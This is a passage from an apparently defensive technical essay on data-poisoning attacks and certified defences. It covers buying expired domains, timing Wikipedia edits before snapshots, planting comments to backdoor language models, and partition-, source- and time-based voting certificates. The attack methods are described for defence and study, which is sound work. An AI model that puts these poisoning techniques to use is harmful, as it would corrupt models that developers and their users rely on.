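Each of these images counts as an insertion under a certificate. Nobody can download an image from an expired domain, so without the attacker, the training set would have contained nothing from that address. The 40,000 images are then 40,000 changes, not 80,000. Certificates that cover only replacements, like those of Rose and Oprea, don't cover this attack.

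These measurements assume a fairly weak attacker who has little money, no special skill and no inside knowledge, and who can't add addresses to the list. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the people who maintain datasets, take snapshots and run download tools are honest, and they leave out attackers who break into websites or intercept downloads. Their figures therefore show that an outsider with $60 could control at least 40,000 images, but they don't set an upper limit.

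The attack also depends on developers not checking that they received the same images as the maintainers. By the time the paper was presented at a security conference in 2024, six of the datasets had begun publishing hashes of the image contents, which make this check possible. Carlini and colleagues had also added the check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But the check was optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. A developer therefore has to find out whether the check was switched on for its own download.

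### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers usually train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If a false edit is on a page when the page is copied, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor undoes it on the live site. An attacker can time edits to be on the page at that moment, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

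The attacker needs to predict when Wikipedia will copy a particular article. At the time of the study, Wikipedia took a snapshot of its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the starting time, and the programs worked at a steady pace. If they copied an article five hours into the last snapshot, they would probably copy it about five hours into the next one.

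Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, but not the time at which it copied each article into the snapshot. It must have copied an article between the last edit that appears in the snapshot and the first edit that doesn't. These edits may be days apart, but each program copies its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues could work out past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and their predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the copy.

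They then measured how long edits last. In 18 months of edit histories, they looked for comments that announce a reversion, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion before the copy, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks in one formula:

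$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\bigl(1 - p_i(a)\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\bigr]$$

D is the set of articles, $\hat t_i$ is the predicted copying time of article i, and a is a correction the attacker applies to all his predictions. The last factor is 1 if he makes the edit before $t_i^{\text{low}}$, the earliest time at which the copy could have happened, and 0 otherwise. The term $p_i(a)$ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest possible copying time. With the best value of a, A is 0.065, so an attacker who edits every article once would get false text into about 6.5% of them.

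The formula counts any edit that might have been too late as too late, which partly explains why the result is so far below 32%. It also allows only one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again. On the other hand, Carlini and colleagues chose the best value of a with hindsight and ignored limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts. They think such measures would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5% of the encyclopedia. They made no edits themselves, so their estimate is based on how quickly editors reverted other people's edits.

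The same method gave rates from 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias are often more predictable because copying takes less time and fewer articles change in between.

Even if the 6.5% estimate is exactly right, a developer can't use it as a bound on reach, because it is an average and reach is the largest number of changes an attacker could make. An attacker who edits 100 articles should expect six or seven of the edits to get into the snapshot, but all 100 might if he is lucky or editors are slow to revert them. The developer therefore has to assume that all 100 get in, unless it can remove them afterwards. Each edited article also counts as two changes, because the edit removes the true version and adds a false one.

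Some false text doesn't need careful timing, because editors leave it in place. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors who repeatedly cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites as a source. DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A claim that looks properly sourced may well last through several snapshots.

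### Posting comments on other people's pages

An outsider can also add text to other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment would end up in a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They replaced comments in the archived pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the programs that prepared Dolma 3, an open training corpus. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the text from the page. Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality.

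Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, the number Graf and colleagues take to be enough for a backdoor.

The attacker would need to post far fewer comments than that, because most of those pages have no comment section. Among pages that do, about 4% of planted comments reach the corpus, so about 6,300 comments would be enough. Some sites require a login or block automated posting, which would raise the number, but he could lower it by first testing his text against the published filters. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, and their result covers only one set of filters.

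An attacker's comment can delete a training example by causing a filter to reject a page that would otherwise have passed, and a certificate has to count that deletion too. One comment can also change several examples if the developer trains on synthetic text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages and train on the new versions. If a developer makes four rewrites of every page, a single comment can alter all four. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed cruder kinds of poison, such as text intended to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that promoted a false belief. The altered rewrites count as changed examples even if the false claim has disappeared, because their text may still differ from what the developer would have had without the attacker.

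Advertisers could not use their ads to change the training data in this pipeline. They can place text on huge numbers of pages, but the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so the archived copy has an empty space where the ad would be. A developer whose crawler runs scripts can't rely on this result.

### Real attempts

Carlini and colleagues checked whether somebody had already used expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M by searching for domains that had changed both owners and images since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, the only confirmed match was a domain whose new owner showed an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed, but they found no sign of an attack among the few thousand domains they examined. This is some evidence that nobody had attacked those two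 datasets by August 2022, but it doesn't cover later downloads or other datasets.

Since then, many reports have described people planting text for AI systems to find, but most don't show that the text affected training. A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search it makes while answering. A poisoning certificate covers only the training data, so a developer needs to know which source the claim came from.

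How quickly a planted claim reaches a chatbot's answers can help show whether it came from training data or a search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about his imaginary talent for eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. That is too fast for a new training run, so they almost certainly found the page through a search. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* reports a similar case, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim appears to have come from a Reddit community devoted to misleading AI systems. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the community had 46,000 followers by August 2026, though it had existed only since January.

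The same posts could still end up in training data, because Google and OpenAI both have agreements with Reddit that let them train on its users' posts, as Forsal.pl notes. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, describes moderators who believe that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments are working brand names into discussions so that AI systems will recommend them. The accounts often have long, ordinary posting histories, and some belong to real people whom the companies pay to take part. If a developer limits how much text it takes from each account, an attacker can get round the limit by posing as many people with separate accounts, known as Sybil accounts. Paid participants are even harder to detect, because each account belongs to a different person.

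The best-documented large-scale attempt is the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin websites that Wikipedia contributors had cited. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network's roughly 150 sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network seems to have few human readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* infers from this that the network's real audience is search engines and the programs that collect training data. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), however, asks whether Russia is really succeeding or whether we are "in the middle of a moral panic".

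DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a directory of its pages. Its 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the about two billion items in each monthly release of Common Crawl, but they are enough to matter when a certificate's budget is a few hundred changes.

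Text that gets into Common Crawl doesn't necessarily get into a model. DFRLab tested this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from a different Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also failed with articles from a Chinese operation called Glassbridge, whose text, like that of the advertisements, appeared only after a script had run. Press releases on Glassbridge's websites didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one of them almost word for word.

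The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether any model had learned from them. Models also don't memorise everything they train on, so an article could have been in the training data even if the model failed to complete it. DFRLab's statement that training data has "already been compromised" is well supported for the RT article, but not for Pravda.

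About 40,000 pages under one group's control reached an archive that developers use. To make a security claim, a developer who trains on that archive has to either show that its own filters remove such pages or count them among the data an attacker can control. The developer doesn't need to settle what the network's owners intended or whether the articles changed any model.

### Workers, suppliers and insiders

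Carlini and colleagues assume that maintainers are honest, while Graf and colleagues and DFRLab study text that outsiders publish. None of them measured how many labels a bribed worker could change, what it would cost to take over a dataset host's account, or how often employees misuse their access, so a developer has to use its own contracts, permissions and logs to work out how much data these attackers could change.

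The number of labels one worker could change is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose the bank hires a firm to label 60,000 repayment histories "repaid" or "defaulted", and the firm divides them equally among 30 workers. One bribed worker could then flip 2,000 labels, which is 4,000 changes if the certificate counts each flip as two changes, or 2,000 if it counts each flip as one. But if a supervisor can edit every worker's labels before delivery, an attacker who bribes the supervisor could flip all 60,000.

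Insiders willing to poison training data may also be more common than developers assume. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project that aims to trick AI companies' web crawlers into collecting harmful training data. An anonymous source quoted in the press said its members work for major US AI companies. Nobody has confirmed this, and the project plans to use the open web rather than its members' access. But a developer that assumes all its employees are loyal should at least write that assumption down.

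### Three attackers

How much of the training data an attacker can change depends on who the attacker is, so anyone making a security claim has to state which attackers it covers. Three attacker profiles show how much this can vary.

The first attacker is an outsider with $1,000 and no inside help. He can buy expired domains, publish his own websites, post comments, edit Wikipedia and open accounts on sites that supply user contributions. He can't edit the developer's storage directly, although a badly protected agent might do it for him. If the developer downloads LAION-400M without checking hashes, he can control at least 200,000 images. At the bank, the same money would get him much less. Since the bank doesn't collect data from the web, he would have to create repayment records that a broker would accept. He could take out small loans and repay them on time, but each record would take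 several months and cost him interest.

A corrupt supplier, such as a broker, a labelling firm or a company that hosts a dataset, can change more of the training data. It can invent examples, alter them or leave them out, and set the labels to match. It also knows what its customer checks, because it has passed those checks before. It can change everything it delivers, and more if it secretly owns other suppliers. For the bank, the broker's friend counts as a corrupt supplier even if his employer is honest. The bank can't see who at the broker added a record, so it has to assume that one dishonest employee could do whatever the broker could.

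An insider with access to storage can edit or delete records after they have passed every intake check, without using any of these routes. He needs that access only briefly before training starts. If he can also alter the training code or the finished models, the certificate doesn't cover his attack, because he no longer has to poison the data. Even if he can write only to the data, he can change the entire training set. Each of the bank's four engineers can change the data behind all 25 models, so a vote among those models can't certify any output against such an insider.

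## Choosing what to count: examples, sources or time

The strength of a certificate against outsiders and corrupt suppliers depends heavily on what it counts. DPA's k counts training examples, but an attacker can change many examples by publishing one page, opening one account or bribing one person. A developer can try to bound how many examples each such act can change, or certify against something else, such as the number of corrupted sources or the length of an attack.

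### How one act becomes many changes

Language models train on pieces of text of limited length, so developers cut long pages into chunks. Suppose a developer cuts a 20,000-token page into 40 chunks of 500 tokens, and an attacker adds a 20-token sentence at the top. Every boundary below the sentence moves, so 41 new chunks replace the 40 old ones, which adds up to 81 changes (40 removals and 41 additions). If the developer joins all its pages into one long stream before cutting, the sentence also moves the boundaries in every later page.

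Augmentation multiplies images in a similar way. Developers often train on several versions of each photograph, such as mirrored or cropped copies. If a developer stores ten versions and hashes each one separately, a single planted photograph can reach ten partitions.

Honest people can multiply a poisoned text too. Suppose an attacker publishes a false press release and 30 news sites print it under their own headlines. None of the 30 articles would exist without the attack, so all of them count as insertions. If texts are assigned to partitions by a hash of their content, the different headlines can send the articles to different partitions. Word-for-word copies do less damage because they all go to the same partition, where together they can change only one vote.

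Synthetic data can spread a change further still. Every rewrite of a poisoned page counts as changed, and the number of changed examples has no obvious limit when the generator's outputs are reused as its inputs. Suppose a developer starts with 200 handwritten questions, then repeatedly draws a few at random, has a language model write a similar one and adds it to the pool. A poisoned question may influence an early result, which then influences later ones. Even a harmless extra question changes the random draws, so the questions generated from then on are different, and a certificate has to count every difference.

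The developer can avoid much of this multiplication by assigning data to partitions before expanding it. Levine and Feizi's proof allows any deterministic training procedure that uses only the model's own partition, so the procedure can include cutting, augmenting and rewriting. The developer hashes the whole page, assigns it to one partition and cuts it up there. An edited page can then change at most two votes, however many chunks it makes, so the certificate in effect counts pages. This doesn't help with the 30 news articles, which are separate pages. A question generator is safe only if each partition runs its own.

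### Steps that compare examples with each other

DPA requires an example's partition to depend on that example alone. Many pipelines meet this condition when they assign examples to partitions, but defeat its purpose in earlier steps where one example determines whether others are kept.

Deduplication, which removes near copies, can turn one insertion into many changes. Some programs link any two pages that are similar enough, treat all linked pages as a group and keep one page from each group. Suppose ten pages on the same subject differ just enough that none are linked. An attacker adds an eleventh that overlaps with all ten, so the program groups all eleven and keeps only one. If it keeps the attacker's page, the developer loses ten pages and gains one, for a total of eleven changes.

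The number of changes one new page can make to the training set depends on the quality filter. A filter that scores each page by a fixed formula adds no further changes, because a new page doesn't affect any other page's score. But if the developer keeps the million pages with the highest scores, a new page can push out one other, which makes two changes. A filter that the developer trains on the collected pages is much harder to bound, because one new page may shift the filter slightly and move any page near the cut-off across it.

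The developer can remove duplicates separately within each partition, but this leaves near copies in different partitions. The developer can also train the filter in advance on data that the attacker couldn't reach. As with a shared pretrained model, the vote then gives no protection if someone has poisoned the filter.

A step shared by all the models can still be worthwhile if the certificate accounts for it. Levine and Feizi's second method, SS-DPA, gives each model the labels from its own partition but also trains it on every image in the training set, without labels. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA certifies at least half of the test images against more than 300 flipped labels, while plain DPA does so against nine insertions or deletions. However, SS-DPA's certificate covers only flipped labels, because an inserted image would reach every model.

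### Counting sources

A developer can avoid most of this bookkeeping by certifying against the number of corrupted sources. Suppose each example carries the identity of its source, and the partition depends on that identity and nothing else. An attacker corrupts s existing sources. He can insert, delete and rewrite as many examples as he likes under their identities, but he can't put another source's identity on an example. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

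1. All examples from one source share a partition, and it is the same partition with or without the attack.
2. The s corrupted sources therefore occupy at most s partitions.
3. Every other partition holds the same examples as before, so deterministic training produces the same model and the same vote.
4. At most s votes change, and the winner's lead shrinks by at most 2s.

The formula for k therefore also gives the number of corrupted sources an output can withstand. A corrupted source affects one vote because it stays in its partition whatever it supplies, whereas an edited record can affect two. A newly created source also falls in one partition and affects one vote.

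When the bank hashed individual records, the friend's four invented borrowers landed in four partitions and changed four votes. If the bank instead gives each of its twelve brokers a partition, the four borrowers can change only one vote, and even 4,000 from the same broker could change only that one. Suppose the twelve models vote 8 to approve, 3 to refuse and 1 to refer. The formula gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2, so the approval withstands any two corrupt brokers.

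Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, proved this result for federated learning, in which clients such as phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server. A malicious client can poison any number of its own examples, or skip the data and send a harmful update directly, so *FLCert* counts malicious clients rather than poisoned examples. It assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, which the client can't change after registering, then trains one model per group and takes a vote. On MNIST, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 81% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against 100 malicious clients.

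Those 100 clients held a tenth of the training data, or about 6,000 digits, while Levine and Feizi's median budget for the same collection was 509 changes. The larger number requires a stronger assumption, that all the poisoned digits come from at most 100 clients. An attacker who altered one digit at each of 101 clients would fall outside the 100-client guarantee but well within a budget of 509 changes.

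Cao and colleagues also describe a version that draws groups of clients at random, much as bagging draws examples. Its guarantee is probabilistic. They set the accepted risk for the whole test set, so the guarantee limits the chance that at least one certificate in the set is wrong.

*SafeNet* (2022) trains one model per data owner. Before the vote, the system tests each model on validation data pooled from all owners and drops any that score below a threshold. The certificate's proof accounts only for the votes of the poisoned owners' models. But those owners also contribute validation data, so they might push an honest model below the threshold and remove its vote too. A separate result partly covers this case by showing that, given enough validation data, all clean models pass with high probability. An auditor should therefore treat the certificate as depending on the size of the validation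 set, even though the formula doesn't include it.

### What source counting costs

The number of sources limits the number of partitions. Cao and colleagues used a dataset that records the movements of 30 people. With 30 models, no output can withstand more than 15 corrupted people, however clear the vote. The bank can have twelve models, and even a unanimous approval withstands only five corrupt brokers, because a tie counts as a refusal.

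Sources also differ in size. Suppose one broker supplies 40% of the bank's records and another supplies 1%. Each broker's model gets one vote, although the small broker's was trained on very little data. The bank could use the data better by splitting the large broker's records over four partitions by a fixed rule. Corrupting that broker could then change four votes, so the bank would have to count it as four sources.

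Honest sources may disagree because their data differ. A broker that deals only in mortgages, for example, produces a model that performs poorly on car loans. Such differences scatter the votes, which shrinks the winning label's lead and makes the certificate smaller even without an attack. *SafeNet* recommends a quick test of the whole ensemble before adopting it, so that owners with very different data can choose another method.

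The derivation also assumes that identities are hard to obtain. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer could simulate many fake smartphones. An attacker who can open 100 Sybil accounts in an afternoon has 100 sources. Counting sources helps where a new identity takes money or time to create, or where somebody checks who is behind it.

On the web, the obvious way to define a source is by its domain, but whether that is a good choice depends on the attack. An attacker who buys six expired domains corrupts six sources, even if those domains host tens of thousands of images. But the comments in the attack that Graf and colleagues studied may be spread over thousands of domains, each of which counts as corrupted. The 30 news sites that reprinted the press release count as 30 corrupted sources, although their owners did nothing wrong. The Pravda network's sites have one operator, but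 they count as one source only if the developer has found that out and grouped them before training.

### Learning from untrusted sources

Separate research examines whether a learner can work out which sources to trust. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019), the learner compares each source with a small trusted dataset using a measure called discrepancy. This is the largest difference, across all the models the learner might choose, between a model's average error on the source's data and its average error on the trusted data. A source with flipped labels has a high discrepancy because a model that does well on the trusted data does badly on the source.

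The learner then gives each source i a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{c_i}}$$

where $d_i$ is the source's discrepancy and $c_i$ is its number of examples. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight in proportion to the amount of data each source supplies. The setting λ controls the balance: a very large value treats all data alike, and a value near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted set. This method needs no limit on how many sources are corrupt, but it does need trusted data, and the theory assumes that each source draws its examples independently from some fixed distribution.

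*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) drops both requirements for corrupt sources. The attacker can see all the data and replace everything in the corrupt sources. The learner has no trusted set, so it compares the sources with each other and accepts those close enough to at least half of the others. If fewer than half are corrupt, every accepted source must be close to an honest one, so training on the accepted data does little harm. As each source supplies more data, the error approaches the best achievable. The proof requires all honest sources to draw from the same distribution.

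This result depends on keeping the sources separate. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single dataset, no amount of data brings the error down to the best achievable. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the same limit applies when all sources are merged before training, even if the attacker can corrupt only certain sources. With three of twelve brokers corrupt, some attack gives a learner trained on the merged data an error above 1/24, or about 4%, with a probability of more than one in twenty. This holds however many records the brokers send, and in a task that some rule could solve without error.

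They also showed that adding sources can't make up for having too little data from each one. If a quarter of the sources are corrupt and each source supplies ten examples, then for any learner there is an attack that leaves its error above 0.3%, with a probability that is the same for twelve sources as for twelve million. With 1,000 examples per source, that lower limit on the error falls to 0.003%.

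These results concern average error, which the broker's friend hardly affects. If he adds four invented borrowers to 5,000 genuine records, he changes any model's average error on that broker's data by at most about 0.08 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a much larger difference between two honest brokers, so neither method would detect him. The bank also can't simply run such a filter before its vote, because a corrupt broker's data could affect which honest brokers the filter accepts, and then more than one vote could change.

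*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) suggests another reason to keep sources apart. It studies linear and logistic regression with training methods that limit the influence of any single example. With H honest and P poisoned examples, these defences can fail completely once the model has about 169H²/P² parameters or more. For 100 honest examples per poisoned one, that is about 1.7 million parameters. In a model with many parameters, each honest example pushes in a nearly random direction and gives little information about the right answer, while the attacker can make all the poisoned examples push the same way.

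If the learner first combines each source's examples and then limits the influence of each source, H and P count sources instead. An attacker gains nothing by posting more under the same name. Each honest source also carries more information, and Hoang conjectures, with an informal argument, that the safe model size would grow in proportion to the number of examples per source. Differences between honest sources would make the model more vulnerable.

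Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, are sceptical of filters in general, at least where participants exchange model updates and can't inspect each other's data. Some filters reject updates that are too far from a reference point. If such a filter is loose enough for participants to learn from each other, it also lets through manipulations of about the same size. Other filters test how an update affects the model's errors. A participant can judge that reliably only with good data of its own, and then it has little to learn from the others. Voting doesn't require judging who is honest, but it also limits learning, since no model learns from another partition's data.

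### Counting time

An attacker who can create accounts and pages at will may still be unable to backdate them. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by its dates. Each example has a birth date, which is when it became available for collection. An attack's duration is the time between the earliest and latest birth dates of the examples the attacker inserted or removed. Its earliness is the time from the earliest of those dates to the end of data collection. Suppose the bank collects records from January to December, and the friend adds invented borrowers in March and April. The attack has a duration of two months and an earliness of ten, however many borrowers he invents.

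Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, suits a developer who updates a model at regular intervals. Each month, the developer trains one new model on the last n months of data, and the most recent models vote. Each update takes only one training run because the older models are already trained.

An attack that lasts t months can affect at most t + n − 1 of these models, because one model is trained in each month of the attack and the last poisoned month remains in the training data for another n − 1 models. For example, suppose n = 3 and the attacker is active in March and April, so t = 2. The March model, trained on data from January to March, is the first affected. The June model, trained on data from April to June, is the last, because the July model's data starts in May. The attack can therefore affect 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 models, those for March through June. For earliness, n makes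 no difference, because an attack that began ten months before collection ended can affect only the last ten models.

The affected models are also consecutive, which makes the certificate stronger. Suppose 15 monthly models vote on a loan, with n = 1, and every third one votes to refuse it, so approval wins by 10 to 5. An attacker who could choose any three models would change three approvals, and refusal would win by 8 to 7. An attacker limited to three consecutive months could change only two approvals, and approval would still win by 8 to 7. The developer has to check every position the attack could occupy, but this requires only the votes and some addition. As with DPA, the collected set needn't be clean.

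Wang and Feizi tested the method by predicting which of 41 sections of HuffPost, an American news site, a headline appeared in. The data cover 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017, with about 2,700 headlines a month. Wang and Feizi left the first 36 months out of the test, and for each later month they used only models trained on earlier headlines. This gave 91,329 predictions in total.

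A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 such models voting, accuracy fell only slightly, and a sizeable share of the predictions withstood attacks lasting as long as six to nine months or starting as early as eight to eleven months in advance. Since 12 of the 24 votes are enough for at least a tie, no certificate of this kind could go much beyond eleven months. At 2,700 headlines a month, a nine-month attack could involve about 24,000 headlines, whereas example-based certificates usually cover a few hundred at most.

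Old data suit some subjects better than others. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest twelve months of data instead of only the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to about 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. A voting model from two years ago also does poorly on new subjects, so a developer whose data change quickly may have to accept fewer votes and a shorter certified duration.

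### When dates fail

The guarantee depends on the assumption that attackers can't set birth dates directly. Wang and Feizi allow them some indirect influence. An attacker can choose when to post, and he can block a genuine upload and submit it again later, which gives it a new date. But they assume he can't give an example a date on which he wasn't active.

This is plausible for HuffPost, where an outsider might submit a headline but the site records the date. It fails when the attacker owns the page, because he can write 24 articles in an afternoon and date each to a different month. If the developer believes those dates, the attack reaches all 24 models, and the developer will describe an afternoon's work as a two-year attack. The benchmark doesn't test this case, because it takes the publication dates as given.

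One of Wang and Feizi's suggestions, using the date when the developer first saw the example, avoids the problem. The developer then has to date the content rather than the address, because otherwise a new image on an expired domain will look as old as its address. If the developer stores a hash of the content with the date of the first download, a changed image gets a new date.

A developer who downloads a large archive for the first time today has no earlier first-seen dates for its contents, so the whole archive falls into one period and reaches one model. The developer could instead use the dates on which a public archive such as Common Crawl saved each page. A page's owner can't backdate those, but the developer then relies on the archive's records as well as its own.

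Even with perfect dates, a certified duration doesn't protect against an attacker who keeps poisoning the data for longer than that duration. The friend can add one invented borrower a month for two years and reach every model that votes. The growth in Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl took place over a year, longer than the six to nine months in Wang and Feizi's test. An attacker who poisons one month and then stops is less of a problem, because after two years, 24 models that each train on a single month will no longer include his data.

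The attack may continue after the attacker stops, though, because other people can repeat his text. If news sites reprint the false press release in March, and bloggers quote it until the following February, each new article has a later date, and that date is accurate. None of these articles would be in the clean set, so the attack lasts twelve months even though the attacker worked for one day. For a text that spreads, the developer needs a limit on how long the copying lasts, which can't be derived from how long the attacker worked.

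### A unit the pipeline can verify

A unit is suitable if the developer's own systems record it when the data arrive, the contributor can't alter that record, and the record stays with the data until the data are assigned to a partition. A printed publication date and an author's name in a comment section both fail this test. If several units pass, the developer should prefer the one that lets it best limit what the attacker controls.

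The bank knows which broker made each delivery, because each broker uses its own connection and password, but it doesn't know which employee added a record. It should therefore count brokers and treat a corrupt employee as a corrupt broker. If a wholesaler sells records through three of the twelve brokers, corrupting the wholesaler counts as corrupting three brokers. A company that collects contributions from users can count accounts if opening one is expensive enough. A developer that has crawled the web for years and kept its logs can count months. Counting examples still makes sense where the intake process limits how many each party can supply, if the developer assigns the examples to partitions before expanding them.

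A pipeline with several write paths can use a different unit for each, because the effect of corrupting any unit is counted in votes. Suppose the bank assigns brokers' deliveries by broker and individually hashes the few records its clerks type in. Two corrupt brokers can change two votes, and one invented record from a clerk can change one more, so the bank needs an output that withstands three changed votes.

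Some data will have no unit that passes. For example, the bank might buy a batch of 50,000 old records from a defunct lender, with no sign of who entered them or when. It can put the whole batch in one partition, so that someone who had forged every record could change only one vote. The drawback is that only one of the bank's models learns from the batch.

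## Turning collection controls into an upper bound

The prices of expired domains and the survival rates of Wikipedia edits show what an attacker can manage, but a developer who relies on a certificate needs a number that the attacker can't exceed. That number has to come from controls on the write paths, such as a limit on how many records each account may submit. The calculation adds up the most changes the attacker could make through each path:

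$$R = \sum_{p} u_p \times e_p \times g_p \times c_p$$

R is the attacker's reach. For each write path p, u is the number of units the attacker can control, such as accounts, domains or bribed workers, and e is the largest number of examples that one unit can supply or alter. The processing multiplier, g, is the largest number of training examples that one collected example can become or affect. The last factor, c, is 1 if the attacker can only insert or only delete examples, and 2 if he can replace them.

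Suppose the bank wants to bound how many training examples one small broker could influence with five accomplices among the bank's customers. The bank accepts at most 40 records from this broker. Each customer with a verified identity may upload one record of a loan from another lender and correct one record about himself. The bank turns every record into two training examples, one showing the loan after one year and the other after two.

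| Write path | Units | Records per unit | Examples per record | Changes per example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's deliveries | 1 broker | 40 | 2 | 2 | 160 |
| Customers' uploads | 5 people | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Customers' corrections | 5 people | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The reach is 190 changes. The broker's examples count twice because a limit on deliveries doesn't stop the broker from leaving records out. At worst, the broker withholds 40 genuine records and delivers 40 invented ones. The uploads count once only if the accomplices would otherwise have uploaded nothing. If they might have sent genuine records, the bank should count the uploads twice as well.

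Every factor has to be the highest value the attacker could achieve, because a product of typical values can be too low. If the attacker alters the same example through two paths, the sum counts it twice, but the total is still a valid upper bound. Leaving out a path makes the total too low, and a path without a limit makes the total unlimited, however strict the controls on the other paths.

The number of units is usually the hardest factor to support. The bank can check the accomplices' passports, but that doesn't show how many other customers the broker has paid. The bank has to state this number as part of its description of the attacker and give a reason for it, such as the cost of recruiting each person. The number of records per unit is easier to support, because software can enforce a limit. A log showing that the intake system refused the broker's 41st record is good evidence of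 that limit, and stronger than a contract that forbids a 41st record.

Finding the multiplier requires reading the processing code and working out the worst case, because running the pipeline with and without a test record shows only how much that record changed, and another record might change more. The last factor depends on who has permission to edit or withhold data and who can only add to it. If the certificate counts sources and each source stays in one partition, the other three factors are unnecessary and the reach is the number of sources the attacker can corrupt.

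Some collection controls set a factor in this sum to zero as long as a stated assumption holds, some cap a factor, and others only lower the rate at which poisoned examples get through. The last kind doesn't produce an upper bound, but developers often list all three together as safeguards.

### Controls that close a path

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short code, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same code. Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainers of an image list publish the hash of every image as they first saw it. The download tool then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. An attacker who buys an expired domain can still put up any image there, but none of his images enter the training set.

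This holds only if the maintainers computed the hashes from the image contents before the attack, the developer received the right hashes, and the tool checked them. Several datasets failed one of these conditions. One LAION release came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which don't change when somebody swaps the image. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a site resizes or compresses an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig had suitable hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could check them.

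Strict checking also discards good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, and even harmless edits, such as cropping or a higher resolution, change the hash. A developer who enforced the hashes would have trained on a third of the original dataset.

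An attacker can still delete images from the dataset when the tool checks hashes. If he takes over a working website and alters its images, the tool discards them, and each one counts as a deletion. The developer should therefore count one change for each of these images instead of two. Images on an expired domain would have been missing anyway, so discarding the attacker's versions doesn't change the dataset.

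A developer can avoid the loss of data by downloading everything once and training only from the stored copy, so that later changes to the websites have no effect. Any poison present at download stays in the copy, though, and the developer has to protect the storage.

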